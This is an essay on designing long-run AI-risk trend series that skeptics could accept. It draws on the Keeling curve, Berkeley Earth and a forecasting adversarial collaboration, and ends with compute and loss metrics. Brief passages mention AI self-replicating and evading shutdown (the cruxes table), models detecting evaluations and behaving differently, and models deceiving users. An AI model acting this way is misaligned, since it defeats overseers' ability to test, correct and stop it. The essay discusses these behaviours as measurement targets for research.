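# Long-run trend series for AI risk that skeptics would accept

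## What a trend series is, and what climate science had

A trend series is a set of repeated measurements of one defined quantity, comparable enough that a change in the number reflects a change in the world. Examples include the inflation rate and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. People who agree on little else can argue from such a series, because any of them can look up an old value and find out how someone arrived at it. Many numbers about AI are published, but few form a trend series, and this matters most in the argument over whether advanced AI could do catastrophic damage. Here, a skeptic means someone who doubts that advanced AI poses severe risk, or that current measurements show it, and whom data could in principle persuade. Skeptics have no particular reason to trust forecasts by people who are already worried, but they can check a trend series themselves.

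In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to track changes. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage economies but learn about AI mostly by calling in experts, which is slow and haphazard. They proposed a public system for collecting AI data, but that still leaves open what data to collect.

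### What the numbers can be about

Nobody can measure the risk from AI directly, but people can measure indicators, quantities that serve as evidence about risk without being the probability of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to estimate risk from indicators. The modelers split a type of attack into factors, such as the chance that each step succeeds and the damage a successful attack would do. They estimate those factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they ask experts how far a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems with a rule for scoring them) should shift each factor, and a simulation combines the answers. Because the shift is expert opinion, a skeptic can reject it while accepting the measured score.

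Partly for this sort of reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises against using indicators to trigger responses automatically. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, and people dispute what they mean when the time comes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 developers' safety policies, found that numerical thresholds are rare. OpenAI has one for AI that improves AI, which is met if a jump as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and that pace continues for several months.

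Indicators of AI risk can measure four things. Inputs are the chips, electricity, money and training computation that go into making AI. Capabilities are what a model can do when given a task. Propensities are what it tends to do, including things nobody asked for, such as deceiving its user. The fourth is harm that has already occurred, which is the only one of the four that people mind for its own sake.

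Any one of these can easily change without the others. A company can double its computing power and hurt no one, and a model that could write an attack program may refuse to. Inputs are comparatively easy to count but are the least direct measure of harm. A series of actual harms is the most direct, but by the time it shows a clear rise, the damage is done. Of the 12 developers in the review of safety policies, 10 tracked little or nothing beyond what their models can do, ignoring, for instance, whether attackers were getting more skilled. Propensities have the shortest history of measurement. In 2021, the example that Whittlestone and Clark worked through was bias in face-recognition software, which performed worse for some genders and skin types. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was still only planning to track unintended model behaviors systematically over time when it wrote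 its *November 2025 progress report*.

Most of the candidate series concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and most of what people want to know about these models can't be measured directly. Psychologists have had the same problem since they began testing intelligence and personality. They use the term construct validity for whether a measure captures what its makers say it captures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. About 78% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample consists of academic conference papers up to 2024,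 so it is better evidence about the field's habits than about any particular test in use now.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes a more hopeful view. It starts from the observation that people care about mathematical ability rather than a score on one mathematics benchmark, and that many flawed benchmarks together might estimate that ability quite well, since their errors should average out. Averaging helps with errors that differ from test to test, but an error that all the tests share will remain however many tests are added. Such an error could arise if every designer aims at problems that current models can almost solve.

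### How the Keeling curve is made

The best-known series in climate science is the Keeling Curve, named after Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. He began measuring carbon dioxide at a weather station on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, in March 1958, and his first reading was 313 parts per million. Levels peak each year in May, and the May 2026 average was 432, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026).

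The routine details of how the number is produced make it hard to dispute. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes the procedure at NOAA, the US agency that has kept a second record at the same site since 1974. NOAA reports the number of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of air, after removing water vapor. This ratio changes only when carbon dioxide enters or leaves the air. The number of molecules in a cubic meter, by contrast, also changes whenever air warms or rises. Water vapor is removed because it dilutes the other gases, so air that measures 413 parts per million when dry would measure about 401 with 3% water vapor in it.

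A pump draws air from the top of a 38-meter tower, and a cold trap freezes the water out. Every hour the analyzer measures gas from a reference tank for five minutes to detect drift. About every two weeks staff run five standard gases of known composition through it. Each day they also run two tanks of known composition that the calculation treats as unknown, so a wrong result reveals a fault. The standards trace back to 15 primary cylinders, which NOAA remeasures roughly every year and a half using pressure, volume and temperature. In April 2019 the agency replaced its infrared analyzer with a laser-based one that works on a different principle. Both depend on the same standards, so the change did not start a new series.

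A hostile reader would probably attack the data selection. In 2014 only 38% of hours counted as background air, which is well mixed and represents a large region. During the day, wind blows up the slope and can bring air from which plants lower down have removed carbon dioxide, so NOAA flags those hours, along with hours in which the readings fluctuate too much. Excluding three-fifths of the year would look bad if done in private, but NOAA publishes the hourly averages with the flags attached, and anyone who dislikes the rule can apply another. Scripps already uses its own rule for picking background air, as well as its own gas standards and analyzers. Between 1974 and 2019 the two sets of monthly averages differed by 0.07 parts per million on average, while the carbon dioxide level has risen by more than 100 parts per million since 1958.

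Budget cuts stopped the carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa for several months in 1964, and eruptions cut the power in 1984 and 2022 (Kalau 2026, *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*). These gaps do little damage to the record because the readings on either side are so dense. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* considers what would have happened if Scripps had instead sent out an expedition every decade or two. People could then reasonably have asked whether the later points were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation, but nobody asks this about the full curve.

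### Why it persuades, and of what

Keeling's carbon dioxide record had a stable method and a physical unit, but it mattered because people already had a theory about what it measured. In 1896, 62 years before Keeling's first reading, Svante Arrhenius had given a quantitative account of how carbon dioxide warms the ground, as Rasmussen (2025) notes in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate*. The record is linked just as closely to emissions. The Scripps program found that emissions data reproduce the curve, including its steepening, if one assumes that 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air. (The IPCC's *AR6 WGI SPM*, the 2021 summary by the UN's climate panel, has land and ocean taking up about 56%, but that is a share of all human carbon dioxide emissions, not of those from fossil fuels alone.) As for the warming itself, Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators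 of Global Climate Change 2025*, put the human-caused part at 1.37 °C in 2025.

A known mechanism also lets scientists make forecasts that can be proved wrong. In *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, Betts, Jones and colleagues predicted that the year's average concentration would be 429.4 ± 0.6 parts per million. A skeptic can easily check that forecast against the measured average.

The Keeling curve did not settle whether anyone should worry. In *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, Keeling, who by then had 19 years of data, called the rise "unquestionable" but treated whether it was a peril as an open question. The argument moved on to other parts of the climate question, including long disputes over temperature records. People still disagreed about carbon dioxide, but over finer points. Keenan and colleagues reported in 2016 that its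 growth rate had paused after 2002. Because the record was shared, Rasmussen could check this against the monthly data, and got a ten-year average growth rate of 1.98 parts per million a year at the start of 2002 and 2.42 at the end of 2014, which leaves little room for a pause.

### Steinhardt's proposal

In February 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed that AI governance should learn from this history. He argued that measurement has helped in three ways: it guides strategy, as the Keeling curve and global temperature records did for climate policy; it shifts incentives, as when satellites made methane leaks traceable to particular operators; and it makes rules enforceable, as laboratory test rigs for cars did for fuel-economy standards. To guide AI strategy, he picked out METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human,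 at which the model has a stated predicted chance of success, usually 50%. By the figures Steinhardt used, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. He also favored the record of training computation, an amount that was growing four- to fivefold a year.

Jack Clark, who has built measurement teams at Anthropic, agreed with the general thesis in his newsletter Import AI. Both men work on measuring AI for a living, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm a little, but not to dismiss it. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times story in The Star, describes the time-horizon chart as an industry-wide obsession.

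In the proposal, Steinhardt conceded the main difficulty, which is that the right quantity to track is less obvious for AI than for climate. Carbon dioxide was a natural choice because scientists understood how emissions lead to warming. Climate scientists had that theory before they had the data, whereas METR already has a striking curve and people are still working out what it measures.

### Where the comparison breaks down

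AI has no agreed unit of risk, and not really one of capability either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the problem by comparison with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody can guarantee that a point on a test is always the same amount of ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but hardly 50% better. Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are real units, but minutes don't seem to measure capability evenly either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability evenly, that single upgrade would have added more capability than the entire history of computing before it. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes a similar complaint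 about the slopes and turning points that people calculate from benchmark charts.

How much this matters depends on the claim. To show that models can do more than they could two years ago, test scores only have to put models in the right order, and Lewis accepts that they mostly do. Showing that progress is speeding up requires a unit, because it involves comparing the sizes of the gains.

An AI trend series also has to track frontier models that developers replace every few months, whereas Keeling's successors sample the same atmosphere he did. The series therefore combines readings of different models, taken at dates the companies choose. Lewis imagines a company that has a much stronger model it hasn't released. If it releases the model all at once, a chart of models' ranks goes up by one step; if it sells a hundred small upgrades over the same months, the chart shows an unprecedented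 burst of progress. NOAA can keep a cylinder of gas as a standard for decades, but a test becomes a poor one once its answers get into the training data. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened by accident with several benchmarks for GPT-4 (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*).

Gasser and colleagues' larger point is that measuring AI can change what is being measured. Carbon dioxide absorbs the same light whether or not anyone measures it, but AI developers compete on public tests and tune their models to them. Frontier models can also sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, which may change how they behave. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, whereas a model may adapt to test conditions without anyone intending it. Gasser and colleagues also argue that every metric becomes less reliable under enough pressure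 of this kind. That seems right for tests of behavior but less obviously right for a count of chips.

Publishing a trend might also affect the trend. The essay *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026) likens the time-horizon chart to Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a computer chip, which chipmakers came to treat as a schedule they had to meet. Its main example is the venture-capital firm Sequoia, which cited METR's data and recommended the performance of long-running AI agents as the exponential curve to bet on. A reader replied that METR published the chart only in March 2025, so it cannot have caused the earlier part of the trend. The chart could still have affected the trend after that date. This worry differs from gaming a test, which makes the measurement wrong. If the chart attracts money that speeds up progress, the measured rise is real, but publishing the chart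 partly caused it.

Finally, the worst feared outcome, such as humanity permanently losing control of AI systems, has never happened, so no one can count how often it has followed a given reading. Climate scientists could consult ice cores reaching back 400,000 years, which show about 200 parts per million of carbon dioxide in ice ages and about 280 in the warm periods between them. AI researchers have no earlier episode of advanced AI to compare with a time horizon of a day or a month. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from a time horizon, they have to argue from mechanism and rely on expert judgment for the quantities. No one has yet derived a relationship between the two, as Arrhenius did for carbon dioxide and temperature.

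## What skeptics doubt and what would satisfy them

Skeptics may be unworried by a steeply rising AI chart for at least four reasons. They may think the test doesn't measure real ability, that the ability will take decades to spread into ordinary use, that it isn't dangerous, or that the people who drew the chart stand to gain from the excitement. Each doubt requires different evidence, so a chart that resolves one may not resolve the others.

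### Who doubts what

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt both the tests and the speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They accept that such a technology can transform the world, but they reject treating AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. A year later, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still called whether AI is normal the fundamental question.

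Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmark and exam scores have poor construct validity as predictors of economic impact. The scores show that methods are improving, but not that anyone has a useful application. Narayanan repeated the point in later slides for a World Bank conference, which describe a big gap between models and products. Such a skeptic would want evidence that test scores predict something outside the test, such as whether people get more work done.

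Their doubt about speed rests on dividing technical change into three stages, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with law. Building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor count most of the recent advances as invention. In fields where mistakes are costly, they expect diffusion to lag capability by decades, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. Someone who believes this can accept every point on a capability chart and still expect slow change. Only data on use would change their mind. The argument is weaker for harms that don't require wide adoption, since a criminal can use an attack program without a regulator's approval.

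Other skeptics expect AI to become very capable but doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. The clearest examples are in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Most of its skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, close to the 88% given by the study's worried experts. Yet the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by then at about one in a thousand. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments shouldn't count for much without real examples.

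Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, longtime critics of the AI industry, distrust what AI companies announce about their own models. In 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Mythos model as better than most security experts at finding software flaws, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed hacking incidents that involved their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI also announced mathematical breakthroughs. Gebru and Bender (2026) write in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that expert checks traced the hacking to poor security and showed the mathematics was less novel than it looked. They add that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. People normally believe an admission that makes the speaker look bad, but they lose that reason to believe a company's admission that its model is dangerous if danger makes the product look powerful.

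Bender (2026) calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term from its first use, in a 1950s funding proposal. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute extends this suspicion to people who warn of existential risk, arguing that they have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. More numbers from AI companies won't answer these doubts, however good the numbers are. Checks by outsiders might, and some claims are easy to check. For example, software can verify a proof step by step, no matter who announces it, though people can still dispute its novelty and who deserves credit.

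### Berkeley Earth

Climate science has a well-documented attempt to answer doubts like these with a new measurement. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Physics Today that he thought the UN's climate panel had failed to deal with five major issues (quoted in Appell, 2017, *Richard Muller on Moving From AGW Skeptic to Believer*). In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (2012), he recalled that problems in earlier studies had made him doubt whether global warming existed at all. He and his daughter Elizabeth founded the Berkeley Earth project to re-examine the land temperature record. Its biggest private backer was the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, which gave $150,000, according to WVU Law's *Berkeley Panel Concludes that Global Warming Is "Real"* (2011). The foundation had also supported efforts opposing mainstream climate science.

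The team took up four objections. One was that earlier groups had selected between 4,500 and 8,500 of roughly 39,000 available stations. Muller explained in a statement to Congress (*I Stick to Science*) how this could mislead unintentionally. A group that prefers long, unbroken records may end up with stations that once stood outside a town and now stand inside it. The other objections were that cities are warmer than their surroundings, that scientists had adjusted the data by hand, and that many stations were badly placed.

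Anthony Watts, a former television weatherman who runs the blog Watts Up With That, championed the placement objection. Volunteers working with him surveyed American weather stations and photographed heat sources near the thermometers. His argument is weak because a thermometer beside a warm wall reads too high every year, and a constant error doesn't produce a trend. *Watts, Surface Stations and BEST* (logicman, 2011) reports that a 2010 study of Watts's own data found no obvious effect of placement on trends. A 2011 study that Watts co-wrote found much the same for average temperatures. A reader replied to logicman that the 2011 study had found biases in daily highs and lows, which might have cancelled out by chance, so the worry about siting had some merit.

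Berkeley Earth designed a method to use almost all the stations, including those with short or broken records. When a record jumped, for example because a station had moved or changed instruments, the program split it at the jump and treated the pieces as separate stations, so nobody had to decide how to join them. It then combined the pieces using a statistical technique that estimates temperatures between stations. Muller described the work as completely automated. To test the objections, the team repeated the analysis using only rural stations and compared well-placed stations with badly placed ones.

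The results came out on 20 October 2011. *Koch-backed research effort finds Earth is warming* (Morello, 2011) reported that land had warmed by about 1 °C since the mid-1950s, in line with estimates from NOAA, NASA and the UK Met Office. According to Skeptical Science's *The BEST Kind of Skepticism*, the rural stations showed, if anything, slightly more warming than the others. When Morello asked NASA's Gavin Schmidt whether this was newsworthy, he answered "No." He had a point scientifically, but the results were news because of who had done the work and because the team posted its data and programs for anyone to rerun.

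In July 2012 Muller went further and attributed nearly all the warming to people. His team had compared the temperature curve with simple mathematical functions, solar activity, world population and carbon dioxide, and carbon dioxide fitted best by far. This fit was weaker evidence for the cause than the station comparisons were for the warming itself. Muller conceded that it didn't prove causality, but argued that any rival explanation now had to fit the data at least as well. He kept many of his other doubts, including about links between warming and hurricanes.

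### A promise and what became of it

Watts had visited the team and helped it select stations. On 6 March 2011 he wrote that he was "prepared to accept whatever result they produce", even if it proved his premise wrong. At the end of that month Muller told a House committee that the preliminary results showed a warming trend very similar to the established one, and that data from good and poor stations agreed. Watts had sent lawmakers a letter attacking the findings before the hearing ended. According to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011), he had also dismissed the early results as based on stations in Japan, then had to apologize because the team had drawn the stations at random from around the world.

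When the papers appeared in October, Watts rejected them because no journal had finished reviewing them. *Spinning and Armwaving Deniers Decide How Best to Deny BEST* (2011) quotes him calling the release "another rush to judgement". It was fair to ask about peer review. Other scientists wanted it too, and even Curry (2011), a climate scientist on the Berkeley team, acknowledged that a number of people had criticized the early publicity. But the promise in March, as quoted, did not depend on peer review. In July 2012 Muller reported that four of the papers had been through extensive scrutiny. Watts was still arguing in December 2015 that station siting matters, in a study that Curry (2015) called robust and important in *Watts et al.: Temperature station siting matters*.

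Watts's stated position shifted, although he didn't describe it as a change. *Climate skeptics perform independent analysis, finally convinced Earth is getting warmer* (Allerton, 2011) reproduces a press report that quotes an earlier document by Watts. In that document, he wrote that nobody could credibly assert significant warming in the 20th century because the instrument data had been tampered with. *Anthony Watts struggles with climate change facts* (Freethought Blogs, 2011) quotes him writing in October 2011 that warming "was never in contention" and that skeptics question its size and causes. Both blogs are hostile to Watts, but both reproduce his own words.

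William Briggs, a skeptical statistician, made a cleaner version of the same argument. In *Briggs on the BEST Climate Data* (2011), he accepted that temperature changes, said that everybody already believed this, and pointed out, correctly at the time, that the new data didn't prove why.

A re-analysis by doubters therefore greatly changed the views of at least one of them, Muller, and made flat denial of warming harder to defend. It is unclear how many other people changed their minds, and Muller may have been easier to persuade than most because he chose the method himself. Watts's promise wasn't binding, because he didn't specify what would count as a result, when, or who would decide.

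### What skeptical forecasters said would move them

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get that sort of commitment in numbers. In 2022 it had run a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there did not change the views of the specialists or the superforecasters much. For a follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, paid for the follow-up, and its staff suggested many of the worried participants.

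This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would settle their dispute. Over eight weeks, the skeptics put in a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarize each other's views. By the end, each group could state the other's case well. But the skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI rather than to the skeptics' arguments.

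The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change people's forecasts if they happened. Nearly all were events that would have to happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, everyone estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The table gives median answers for some of them.

| If this happens by 2030 | Skeptics: how likely | Skeptics: risk if so | Worried: how likely | Worried: risk if so |
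|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
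| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

(Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.)

The question in the first row was the best one for bringing the two sides together. A positive finding would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten, and the lack of one would lower the worried group's estimate to about 23%. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from the two sides only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The change is small partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%. A 10% chance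 of a 1% risk already comes to 0.1%.

The lower rows are discouraging for anyone designing a trend series. Faster growth wouldn't have changed either median, and neither would a law requiring testing before release. The median skeptic said that AI solving new mathematics problems would hardly matter. AI has since solved such problems, which by their own account gives these skeptics little reason to worry more. They said they would respond to AI doing harm or seeking power in the real world. Two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would have raised their estimate to 1.3%, and they also reacted strongly to the idea of an AI swinging an election on its own initiative. A drop in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would have halved their estimate.

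Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would be swayed if superforecasters changed their minds, but not if alignment researchers did. This could be tribal loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it's more likely that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons. Either way, this helps explain why it mattered that Muller ran Berkeley Earth.

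The study was small, and most of the rankings could be due to chance. Participants had ten minutes for most questions and answered in the spring of 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to outcomes that then occurred, and specialists 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. A full comparison would also count the predicted advances that didn't happen. Underestimating AI's abilities also doesn't make someone wrong about its dangers, and these skeptics said their disagreement was about the dangers.

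### Eight conditions

Together, the temperature dispute and the forecasting study suggest eight conditions for a series that a skeptic could accept.

- The quantity has a definition that leaves little to the judge. In the forecasting study, both groups cared whether AI would pursue goals such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this moved neither median, and one participant complained that everything depended on who was judging.
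- The method stays the same, or its keepers mark the date on which it changed. Weather stations moved and got new instruments, which is why Berkeley Earth cut the records. An AI series needs similar treatment when the tasks, the scoring or the software around the model changes.
- The data are open. *A new release from Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature* (2012) offered the project's code and data to anyone, whereas a commenter on Curry's 2015 post about Watts's study mentioned having asked for the data back in July 2012. Because answers to AI tests can leak into training data, the keepers may have to show some tasks only to critics who agree not to pass them on.
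- Critics have reproduced the number. Peter Thorne, a climate scientist who thought Berkeley Earth's work useful but not very novel, still told Morello that he wished ten more groups were looking at the problem. Reproduction by an opponent is also the best reply to people who distrust the measurers, because it doesn't require anyone to trust them.
- The keepers log every revision, with its date, its reason and its effect on the trend. Watts had accused the keepers of temperature records of tampering in one direction. With a log, anyone can add up the revisions and see whether they lean that way.
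- People on both sides commit to predictions before the reading, with a number, a date and a referee. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizons, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes.
- The series could reassure as well as alarm. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened she would go up to 28%. To be consistent she must then go down to 15.7% if it doesn't happen, since the two figures, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%. If the keepers would treat every possible reading as a reason for more worry, no reading is evidence of anything.
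- Someone has argued the link from the number to harm, step by step, so that a critic can attack a particular step. Briggs could accept the temperature record and dispute the cause because these were separate claims.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. A series with no argued link to harm can still settle whether AI's abilities are growing, but skeptics won't be persuaded by any series that outsiders can't check. Even a capability series that meets every condition doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's point about diffusion. That requires a separate series on how people use AI and which decisions they hand over to it.

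### Whom to aim for

One objection is that none of this will work, because people who don't want to believe a number can always find a reason not to. Watts is the main example, and well-informed people in the forecasting study barely changed their views after two months of good-faith discussion. Muller told Morello, "We can't win over the deniers." He wanted to persuade a large group in between, whom he called "properly skeptical people".

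The participants in the forecasting study spent most of their time on arguments and forecasts and had no new measurements to examine, so the result is less discouraging than it looks. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted and 24% said they hadn't. The other 41% or so said it was complicated, often because each side had learned where its theory held.

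In the replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader argued that worried people carry more of the burden of proof because they predict a break with everything that has happened so far, and that this is why their arguments have so many steps. Another agreed about the cause but didn't think it excused the length, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second reader seems right, which is a reason to prefer measurements where they exist. But that doesn't make it reasonable to demand a record of past catastrophes before taking the risk of a first one seriously.

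It is fair to ask skeptics to say in advance which result would change their view and by how much, as the superforecasters did. Narayanan and Kapoor have made a prediction that adoption data could contradict. Gebru and Bender want policymakers to listen to independent experts, so a series kept by outsiders would be useful to them, particularly if it might show that a company's claims are exaggerated. Skeptics who move on to a new question, as Briggs did, still deserve a hearing if they don't reopen the old one. There is little point in designing a series to persuade people who won't name any result in advance, and it can be useful without their agreement.

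Skeptics seem to pay more attention to one another than to people worried about AI risk, so whoever maintains a trend series should probably involve a few respected skeptics from the start. They could help choose the definition of what is measured, record their predictions before the first measurement, and then calculate the results themselves.

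## Compute, chips and training loss

Computation is AI's closest equivalent to carbon emissions. A developer has to buy or rent chips, power them and run them for weeks or months to produce a new model. Someone who distrusts every test of what models can do may still accept a count of chips or megawatts. Quarterly chip sales are like annual emissions, and the chips in service are like the carbon dioxide already in the air, though chips go out of use much faster than carbon dioxide leaves the air.

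### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, people usually estimate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it reads. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about four more operations. Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

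If a developer keeps the parameter and token counts secret, outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed that the chips reach. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and manages 40% of that. Then about 35,000 chips would need 100 days for the run above. If the true share were 30% or 50%, the same chips would do 0.9 × 10^26 or 1.5 × 10^26 operations in that time. Guessing parameters and tokens can produce a larger error, since two guesses that are each off by a factor of two can make the product off by a factor of four.

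Errors of that size matter less for a trend than for a single model. Steinhardt cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of four- to fivefold growth per year, which compounds to a thousandfold or more over five years. If a few estimates were off by a factor of three, some too high and some too low, the trend would hardly change.

Errors that all go in the same direction are more serious. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some used far fewer, including models that advanced the frontier. The total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply there,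 Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the claim covers only most of them. Even so, if outside estimates for other companies are also too high, the training-compute series rises too steeply in recent years, and nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

### Chips, capacity and power

Series on chips and buildings can be compiled without relying on what developers disclose about particular models. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' figures. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, it grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Sales can also slow or fall, so the series could reassure people as well as alarm them.

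Another possible series is the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Suppose this capacity doubled every six months while the computing power of newly sold chips doubled every nine months. The two results wouldn't conflict, because one would measure new sales and the other how much agent work all the chips in service could do. But people could quote the agent figure to alarm or the sales figure to reassure, so those who maintain a public series should choose its headline number before they know the result.

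Epoch tracks data centers using satellite images, permits and public statements. Electricity data is useful mainly for checking other claims. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 900 megawatts for its computers can run about 600,000 chips. An announcement of two million chips at that site would be wrong.

No estimate of this kind is as precise as a carbon dioxide reading. Growth rates are more reliable than levels, because an estimate that is always 30% too high still gives the correct doubling time. The main risk is an error that changes over time, for example if more and more chips go to buyers who don't report them. Chip counts also include chips used to answer customers' questions rather than to train models. To address this, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI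 companies publicly measure three things, including how they allocate compute, and that outside evaluators check the numbers.

### What loss measures

Pretraining loss lies somewhere between inputs and capabilities. In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the result. Give the model some text it hasn't seen, note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average them:

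loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should adopt the measure as a shared metric. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. This means that GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, GPT-4 about 40%, and the newest models more than 45%. That sounds like a small improvement for a period in which AI went from chatbots to solving famous mathematical problems, and it is a first hint that equal steps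 in loss don't mean equal steps in ability.

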